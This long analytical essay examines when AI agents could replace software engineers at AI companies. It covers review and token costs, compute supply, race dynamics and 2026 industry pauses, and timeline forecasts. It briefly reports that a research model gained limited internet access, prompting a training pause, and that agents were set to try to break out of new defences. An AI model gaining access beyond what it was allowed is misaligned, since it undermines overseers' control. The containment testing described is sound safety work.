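Even if agents could do an engineer's whole job, companies might prefer to keep engineers to check the agents' work. Suppose an engineer who earns $65 an hour, about the American median, spends half an hour reviewing each change that an agent makes. The review costs $32.50. Let e be the share of changes with a serious mistake, and D the damage such a mistake would do if nobody caught it. If reviewers catch every mistake, and the cost of fixing mistakes is ignored, review is worthwhile when:

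e × D > $32.50

If 5% of changes contain a serious mistake, review pays for itself whenever a mistake would do more than $650 of damage. If only 0.5% do, the threshold rises to $6,500. An error in a bank's payment system could easily cost more than that, but one in a meeting-room booking tool probably wouldn't. Full replacement should therefore become profitable first where mistakes cost little, and a company may keep some people to review code long after it stops needing people to write it.

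However, reviewers limit how much work a company can get from its agents. At half an hour per change, one engineer can review 16 changes in an eight-hour day. If agents could produce 1,600 changes a day, the company would need 100 engineers to review them all. This need for reviewers creates the pressure to automate that Barnett and colleagues describe, and the pressure grows as agents become faster.

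Existing companies may be slow to respond to this pressure. Gwern, in *‘tech economics’ directory*, argues that automation spreads slowly because companies would have to redesign processes built around human workers. A new company could organize itself around agents from the start. This inertia would delay the replacement of programmers in banks and hospitals, but it matters much less at an AI company that is already changing how it works.

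### Prices per token and costs per task

An AI replacement must also cost less to run than the people it replaces. Companies currently tend to spend far less on AI coding tools than on developers' wages. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, cites Anthropic data showing that Claude Code typically costs companies $150 to $250 per developer per month. That is around 2% of the median American developer's wages of about $11,300 a month. Nearly a quarter of the technology leaders in a Gartner survey reported spending $200 to $500 on coding tokens, and about 6% reported spending more than $2,000.

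Autonomous agents can cost much more than assistants because they make many more calls to the model, and each call usually includes the record of earlier steps. If every step adds c tokens to the record, n steps require the model to process:

c × (1 + 2 + ... + n) = c × n(n + 1)/2

Ten steps therefore use 55c tokens and 100 steps use 5,050c, about 92 times as many for a task ten times as long. In practice, costs grow more slowly, because agents can shorten the record and companies charge less for text that the model has recently processed. El-Ramly cites tests in which these discounts reduced costs by 41 to 80%. Costs are also unpredictable, since one attempt can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another at the same task.

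Estimates of how fast these costs are falling, if at all, depend on what is measured. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025, so their figures include the extra tokens that newer models use. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. For programming, their best estimate was a factor of 4.7, but they had too little data to rule out no fall at all. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, an online analysis of a set of programming exercises, found a much faster fall, with costs halving every one to two and a half months.

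Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even as computing gets cheaper. If its price falls to a tenth but a new record takes 100 times as much computing, the record costs ten times as much as the last one. In the few models the researchers could compare, however, higher spending explained only a small part of the progress on programming.

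Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that the price per token across the whole market, adjusted for model quality, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 59%), with no decline in the last seven months of that period. Gundlach and colleagues found a much faster decline, partly because they followed the cheapest models at each level of performance.

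Zhu's data can't show whether the price per completed task rose or fell. They include only one measurement of each model's token use, made in the summer of 2026, so they can't show how token use changed. The November 2026 version of the paper withdrew the August version's result on the price per task. Zhu also mentions an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, but could not test it because the data covered too few of the cheapest models.

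If the first automated coder is expensive, it matters a great deal how fast its running costs fall. Suppose it costs 20 times as much to run as the engineers it replaces. If costs fall by a factor of five a year, it will match their wages in about 1.9 years (ln 20 / ln 5). If costs fall by 40% a year, this will take almost six years. An AI company might use the system before then, but few other employers would.

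Gartner (2026) predicted in June that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects developers to use many more tokens, suppliers to charge by usage instead of by subscription, and investment costs to push prices up. This is a consultancy's forecast, and it would require a large rise in spending. A developer who now spends $250 a month would have to spend 45 times as much to reach the median American developer's wage, and one who spends $2,000 would have to spend six times as much.

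Gartner also predicted in August that the computing cost of each task an agent carries out would increase more than fivefold through 2028. By itself, a fivefold increase would bring the heaviest users' costs close to a developer's wage but leave typical users' costs at about a tenth of it. In March, however, Gartner forecast that running a very large model would cost AI companies over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Both forecasts could be right if agents use far more tokens per task. If the price per token fell by 80%, for example, a task would need 25 times as many tokens to cost five times as much.

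Even if Gartner is right, spending more than a salary on AI could be worthwhile. An agent that costs 1.2 times an engineer's salary and does the work of three engineers would save the company money. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* nevertheless reports that some organizations have cut back on Claude Code because of its cost. But the customers who account for most of Anthropic's revenue are spending more. By September 2026, a group of customers was spending about $900 for every $100 it had spent a year earlier.

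### If investors withdraw first

Developers must pay for chips and data centers before they know what a new system will earn, so investors could lose confidence before an automated coder works. Khaleej Times reports a global selloff of AI and technology shares in October 2026, as investors began to doubt that spending on data centers would pay off quickly. According to Reuters, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week. Such valuations can also rise just as quickly.

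Some developers could continue for a while without new investors. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, which would cover its computing agreements for about 1.6 years at the maximum average rate, even with no revenue. Losing new investment would be more dangerous if revenue fell at the same time, because the company has to book much of its computing power years before it knows how much customers will use.

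A crash in AI investment would probably delay an automated coder by making developers cut their largest training runs. It would prevent one only if nobody with enough money ever tried again. The chips, published methods and open-weight models would remain, and some hardware would be cheaper. But if investors withdrew because progress had stopped, that would be a sign that the remaining problem was harder than expected, and more money might not solve it.

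### Chips, electricity and permits

Investors can't immediately buy computing power that hasn't been built. A May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Another Epoch AI analysis found that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Memory makers can build more factories, but this takes years.

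Electricity and permits limit how quickly developers can use the chips they buy. A data center needs a grid connection or its own generators, and a local government may refuse to permit the data center. A refusal usually affects only one site, so the developer can look for another. To prevent an automated coder this way, governments would have to refuse permission in nearly every place with enough power.

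If the system needs k times as much computing as the developer has, and the developer's supply grows by a factor of g each year, the developer has to wait ln k / ln g years. For example, a developer that needs 16 times as much computing as it has would wait two years if its supply quadrupled annually, or four if its supply doubled. It would wait forever if its supply stopped growing before it had enough, or if the necessary computing always cost more than anyone could pay.

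Growth in the leading developers' computing could slow considerably once they use most of the world's AI computing, because they could no longer get much more by outbidding other users and the total supply would have to grow. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that they had not yet reached that point, but that Anthropic and OpenAI might rapidly increase their share over the next few years. Continued growth after that would require "an economic transformation". If an automated coder needs much more computing than developers can get by outbidding others, the delay could be long.

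### Keeping the system or selling it

Building one system for internal use is easier to justify. An automated coder, as defined, can use 5% of a company's computing power. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so 5% would be about $900 million a year at that rate. A company could recover this cost if the AI's code let it do the same research and serve the same customers with 5% less computing, even without counting savings on salaries.

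This threshold is higher when chips are scarce, because the company could otherwise use them to serve customers. Anthropic earned about $1.82 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, so on this rough measure the AI would need to save about 9% instead of 5%. That still seems achievable for a system that could do the work of all the company's engineers. Faster research could be worth far more, particularly if rivals were close behind. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing the system, but the company could recover some of it by selling the same model or a weaker version.

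Selling the system widely offers a much larger reward, since American developers' wages alone are $250 billion a year. But many customers would have to trust the system, and serving them would take far more computing power. The heaviest users of coding agents now spend about $2,000 a month each. If employers replaced every American software developer with AI at that price, they would pay about $41 billion a year. That is 2.3 times Anthropic's total annual spending on computing at its early 2026 rate, so even at that low price AI companies would probably need to add a great deal of capacity.

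## Can developers or governments hold back while others compete?

A company that would rather wait may still build an automated coder because it expects a rival to build one first. The first test of this argument came in 2026, when AI companies paused training, the U.S. government cut customers off from a model, and the heads of the leading laboratories asked for limits on their own work. These measures probably delayed progress by weeks at most, and few of them reduced a developer's lead by much.

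### When going ahead is the best choice

Suppose companies A and B could each build an automated coder, and each has to decide whether to build it without knowing what the other will do. The table lists both companies' scores for each outcome on an arbitrary scale, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A scores 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go ahead and each scores 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

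Mutual restraint becomes stable, meaning that neither company gains by breaking it, once going ahead alone is worth less than holding back together. This could happen if the risk of an accident cuts the value of going ahead alone from 4 to 2. A then does best by holding back if B holds back, but by going ahead if B goes ahead, so each company needs some confidence in the other. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, holding back scores 3q on average and going ahead scores 2q + (1 - q), so A does better by holding back only if q is more than one half.

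A penalty removes the need for the companies to trust each other. If a law in the original game took 2 points from any company that went ahead, each would do best by holding back, whatever the other did.

Repetition can also help companies hold back. A company that breaks an agreement gains one point immediately, but if its rival retaliates from then on, it loses two points in every later round. Breaking the agreement therefore leaves the company no better off if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. But the rival has to notice the breach, and a superhuman coder might speed up its owner's research so much that no later round matters.

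In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies also wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. That matters if each company would slow down only if it were confident that the others would too.

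A developer's choice also depends on how much worse it thinks the outcome would be if someone else won. A commenter on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If rivals would certainly continue, stopping alone lowers the chance from 80% to 60%. But the company's decision might influence theirs. Suppose stopping has a probability q of making everyone stop, and a slower joint effort would go well 95% of the time. Stopping is then better if:

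0.95q + 0.6(1 - q) > 0.8

This requires q to be above 57%. Two companies with the same fears could therefore choose differently if they disagree about how rivals would react.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c - s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

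A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 - e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is d × s × e/µ. The cost is that the team's AI is less safe if it wins, which it would do with probability 1/n anyway, so the expected loss is d/n. At equilibrium the two are equal, which gives:

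s = µ/(e × n)

If the right side is 1 or more, all teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity, e, leads two teams to choose complete safety and lowers the chance of disaster with five teams to 60%.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a smaller lead is less cautious unless both leads are large enough to reach that maximum.

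The model assumes that somebody builds powerful AI, that no team can stay out of the race, and that no government can stop it, so it can't show that competition makes powerful AI inevitable. It does explain how a company could sincerely want to be careful and still hurry, and it identifies fewer teams, less enmity and a larger lead as things that would help.

### Why the number of developers matters

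If ten developers can build a system and each independently has a 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 89%. With only two developers, it would be 36%. To bring it below 10% with ten developers, each developer's chance of going ahead would have to fall to about 1%.

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that three to five U.S. companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. If each of four to six developers independently had a 20% chance of going ahead, the probability that at least one would do so would be 59 to 74%.

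But developers don't decide independently, and a common rule would connect their decisions. Suppose a law has a 70% chance of working. If it works, it cuts each of the ten developers' chances to 1%, and if it fails, they stay at 20%. The probability that someone goes ahead is then:

0.7 × (1 - 0.99^10) + 0.3 × (1 - 0.8^10) ≈ 33%

Averaged over both cases, each developer has a 6.7% chance of going ahead. If ten developers each had that chance independently, at least one would go ahead 50% of the time. The law does better because it makes the developers hold back together, whereas ten independent developers would each have to decide to hold back.

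A shared supplier could have the same effect, since all the leading developers need advanced chips. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra testified to the Senate that access to those chips and the tools for making them is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra, 2025). But export controls hold back only Chinese developers. To restrain everyone, governments would also have to limit the chips that American companies can buy or how they use them. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) favors capping the computing that companies devote to AI research.

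### How far behind are the rivals?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, estimates that leading U.S. companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei had a reason to stress small gaps, because he was explaining why a six-week delay was costly for his company. But his figures are consistent with the earlier estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by a few months to a year.

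These gaps limit how much delay one developer can cause. If the leader stopped for good and everyone else carried on at the same speed, a given system would arrive only a few months later. If all U.S. companies stopped, it would arrive six to twelve months later, enough time for about two to four doublings of the time horizon at the fastest measured rate.

The delay could be longer, because followers partly depend on leaders. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the leaders stopped, the followers would soon have nothing stronger to learn from. But researchers who lost their jobs at an American company might take their knowledge to a competitor.

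Chinese developers are also entering the market for coding agents. TechCentral.ie reports that DeepSeek has launched Super-Agent, an open-source program for autonomous programming meant to compete with Claude Code. The prototype can follow a conversation between developers and suggest solutions without being asked. DeepSeek has raised about 100 billion yuan (€13.3 billion) and is preparing to go public. The launch shows that a well-funded Chinese company is pursuing the same goal, though it is not evidence that Super-Agent works as well as Claude Code. American restraint would leave DeepSeek more customers but otherwise do little to change its incentives.

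Anthropic argues that chip controls will largely determine how close this competition becomes. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens the controls, keeps its advantage in computing and has its best chance of cooperating with China on safety. In the other, Chinese companies use loopholes to catch up. A larger American lead would give American companies more time to be careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But controls that China sees as hostile could increase enmity, which in that model makes everyone less careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its competitors.

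### What the measures of 2026 stopped

Only some of the year's measures affected training, and most applied to a single company.

| Measure | What it stopped | For how long | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hold on Claude Mythos, February | Release | About four months | No |
| U.S. directive on Claude Fable 5, June | Use by customers | 19 days | No, it applied only to Anthropic |
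| OpenAI's first pause, announced in August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Partly |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | No |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Planned October release | No end date announced | No |
| Anthropic's delay, announced in November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Not by early December |

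The June directive shows how quickly a government can stop people from using a model that runs on one company's computers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. In practice, all customers lost access, and among the developers in Hua's study, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 fell below 1%. Like any limit on use, the order came too late to prevent arrival, and it left Anthropic free to train other models.

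Holding back a release doesn't prevent arrival either. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that keeping Mythos back from February to June had probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If one of those models were an automated coder, it would already have arrived, and its owner could keep it off the market and use it to develop the next model.

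Pauses in training come closer to preventing such AI from arriving. After a security incident and early signs that its next model might be capable of dangerous cyberattacks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also put its largest planned run on hold while continuing smaller-scale training and tests. It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing the new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

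Two weeks is about a sixth of an 89-day doubling time, so if all progress had stopped for two weeks and then resumed at the old rate, the time horizon on any later date would have been about 10% shorter than without the pause. The real effect was probably smaller, because only some of the work stopped. In a briefing during this period, reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

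Anthropic partly matched this pause, saying on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. But OpenAI paused again in September because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and two days into that pause Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI first tested its new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them.

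### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the trained parameters, from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and said no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others would follow, but that smaller-scale research continued.

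The six-week delay is nearly half of an 89-day doubling time, but in Lifland's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because a pretraining run is only one part of research. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff can keep improving training methods and existing models, then use what they learn in the delayed run.

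Lifland expects another of Anthropic's measures to have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Each new model brings another such delay, which slows the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that applying the rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

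Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a rule of this kind would mean a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. This generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on Lifland's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. But they suggest that a modest rule affecting the feedback loop could matter more than a well-publicized delay to one training run.

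Nobody outside the company can easily verify such measures. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Rivals can hardly match a pause, or retaliate when one is broken, if they can't tell whether it is happening.

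### Agreements without enforcement

The leading companies have publicly agreed that progress should slow down. Amodei published the first part of his essay on 12 September. In it, he proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and coordinating with China while keeping the export controls. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

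Agreement like this is weak evidence that the companies would stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can say "we will slow down if everyone else does" and then go ahead without penalty. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but they list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI postponed its sale while it continued its safety work.

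On 29 September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to police themselves. It encourages embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has begun working with, but it doesn't stop companies from training, releasing or using any AI system. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and, according to Reuters, to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Communication could help each government judge what the other is doing, but neither promised to slow down.

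The companies asked for more on 30 November. Amodei proposed letting the government block training runs and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies required to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Yet according to Ya Libnan's article, there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

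David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance that small companies can't. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. Both objections concern who would benefit from a law or abuse it, not whether it would slow the leading developers. Rules that only large companies could afford might even leave fewer developers to restrain.

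Amodei gives a reason to think restraint can spread without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the payoff table, this raises the reward for holding back. But Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there encourages its rivals to build more powerful systems faster. Evaluators and safety tests can spread through recruiting because they slow a company down very little, but a long pause is much harder to copy.

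Even a strict American law would not apply to China. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, then negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

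The two disagree mainly about how long a slowdown has to last. If a few extra months are sufficient, American companies can slow down that long and still be ahead, and a domestic law may be enough. If it takes years, no country can do it alone without being overtaken. Lifland's plan reduces the risk of being overtaken, because a pause of a few months uses up only part of the lead, but nobody has tested whether the plan would persuade China.

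### Delay or choice?

Events in 2026 fit the view that restraint only delays AI development. Every training pause so far has ended or has a planned end, and the company that began it decides when it is over. While Anthropic was preparing its delay, Google kept releasing models, including four between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably say that barriers of this kind have not changed the technology's direction.

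The same events show that developers and governments can stop when they choose to. OpenAI twice interrupted work on its most valuable models while the whole industry was competing intensely. The U.S. government took a new model away from its customers three days after its release. Investors didn't obviously punish restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made the news, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

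There is good evidence that developers can choose to hold back, but almost all of it concerns pauses shorter than the gaps between rivals. A company that is several months ahead can stop for two weeks without losing its lead. The main exception is the four-month hold on Mythos. Anthropic lost part of its lead because of that hold, but it was a decision about release.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company replaced this pledge with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Although Anthropic has argued publicly for caution, the change follows the reasoning of the payoff table, since a pause might have meant falling behind. The older cases of restraint, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, mostly involved weaker competition or slower rewards,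 so they give little reason to expect a developer to behave differently.

Laws might change this, and eleven weeks without one is too short to conclude that none will come. Until one does, Anthropic's decision in January 2027 may be the most informative test. The company has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. If it extended the delay by several months while OpenAI and Google continued, it would give up its position in the race, which no leading developer did in 2026.

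## How likely do forecasters think it is, and what do they assume?

Recent forecasts of when AI will be able to replace the programmers or researchers at an AI company mostly fall between 2027 and 2033. The best-known group of forecasters changed its dates by several years within twelve months. For most of these dates, the forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

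In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. It can be much later than the most likely year because many later years, each less likely on its own, can add up to a large share of the probability. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

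The research behind the scenario includes three overall forecasts for the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic worked on it with FutureSearch, a forecasting group.

| Forecaster, April 2025 | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The assumptions behind these forecasts are unclear. The page presenting them excludes catastrophes, slowdowns and supply disruptions, but also describes the overall forecasts as taking geopolitics and the economy into account. Readers therefore can't tell whether to lower the forecasts further for the chance that a government intervenes.

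### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

All three forecasters first estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, would separate such an AI from a superhuman coder. Adding up their median estimates for each hurdle in between gives about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. When estimates are skewed, the sum of the medians isn't exactly the median of the total, but the sums still show how much the forecasters disagreed.

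Schwarz, who took part for FutureSearch, explains the difference in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. The largest part, 14 months, comes from work without tests or other feedback. If a project takes people six months, he argues, they may need about as long to produce training data for it or to check an AI's attempt, so developers can hardly teach an AI such work in much less time. Agents do still struggle most without feedback, but Claude Fable 5.2's gain of 20 percentage points on sudo L7 within a few months suggests that developers can improve judgment faster than this argument implies.

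FutureSearch allowed eight more months than the others for changes to very large codebases, and ten more for unforeseen difficulties, such as getting many agents to divide up a project. It also allowed seven more months for cost and speed, because it expected the price of a token to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate of fiftyfold. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the cost of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, which is closer to FutureSearch's estimate.

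FutureSearch's overall median was November 2033, later than its model's median of January 2032. Schwarz attributes the difference mainly to the chance that governments will intervene, a crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan will occur, the leading companies will suffer setbacks, or those companies won't prioritize superhuman coders. So the 2033 date, unlike most others, reflects doubts about whether developers will build the system as well as whether they can.

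### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method extrapolated METR's time horizons. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of one and a half working months, which is ten doublings away. Lifland guessed ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. His central guess is about 16 doublings away. At a constant doubling time, Jurkovic's threshold would take almost four years to reach and Lifland's about six.

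However, each of them gave a probability of 40 to 45% to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + ... + 0.9^(n-1)) = 45 × (1 - 0.9^n) months

Jurkovic's threshold then takes 29 months to reach, and Lifland's takes 37. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so any horizon, however long, is reached within 45 months. The curve goes to infinity near the end of 2028.

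In 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model that concentrated on this curve. The main objection was that the result hardly depends on how good AI was at the start. If AI in March 2025 could manage only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the curve would still reach Jurkovic's threshold, just ten months later. The physicist also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic research by only 3 to 30%. The physicist then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well, one giving an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

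Lifland and Jurkovic had argued for acceleration on the grounds that people seem to need less new skill to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day tasks. They admitted this might not be true of AI, and even if it is, it doesn't justify the 10% figure. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms but disagreed about the general approach. He had already revised the model in response to earlier feedback, which moved his median from 2027 to 2029 with the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 with the other method.

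Lifland had never fully trusted the model. In an August 2026 AI Futures Project update, he said that his median had been 2030 when the model's was December 2028, and that 2030 now looked more accurate.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with one that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had. A significant reason was the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

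The new model tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. In the original version, a forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need, the current doubling time, and how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. These choices determine how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The model then simulates how effective compute grows, including AI's contribution to research, until it reaches that amount.

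A simplified calculation shows how much each choice matters. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at four hours (the figure Naam reports for Claude Mythos Preview), the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows at a steady rate.

| Each doubling takes | Months until a one-year horizon | Months until a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 24 | 27 |
| The same time | 36 | 42 |
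| 10% more time than the last | 54 | 69 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the table, that choice changes the date by 3 to 15 months, while the change in difficulty moves it by 30 to 42 months. The difficulty parameter can have a larger effect in the real model, where it alone can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR has too few very long tasks, where the parameter matters most, to determine its value.

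### Extrapolating the speed-up instead

Because of this weakness, the AI Futures Project added two other methods in August 2026. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of the method assumes that (uplift - 1) grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that (uplift - 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

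log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. In the full model, growth accelerates as AI approaches full automation, so the date is earlier. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update, the model's website gives a median of October 2027 for Kokotajlo's version of this method, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

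A target uplift is easier to choose than a target time horizon, but nobody knows the starting uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. METR thought the study's results were biased downward because enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees estimated their uplift at 4 on average. With the other numbers unchanged, the simple calculation gives April 2030 for a starting uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for a starting uplift of 4.

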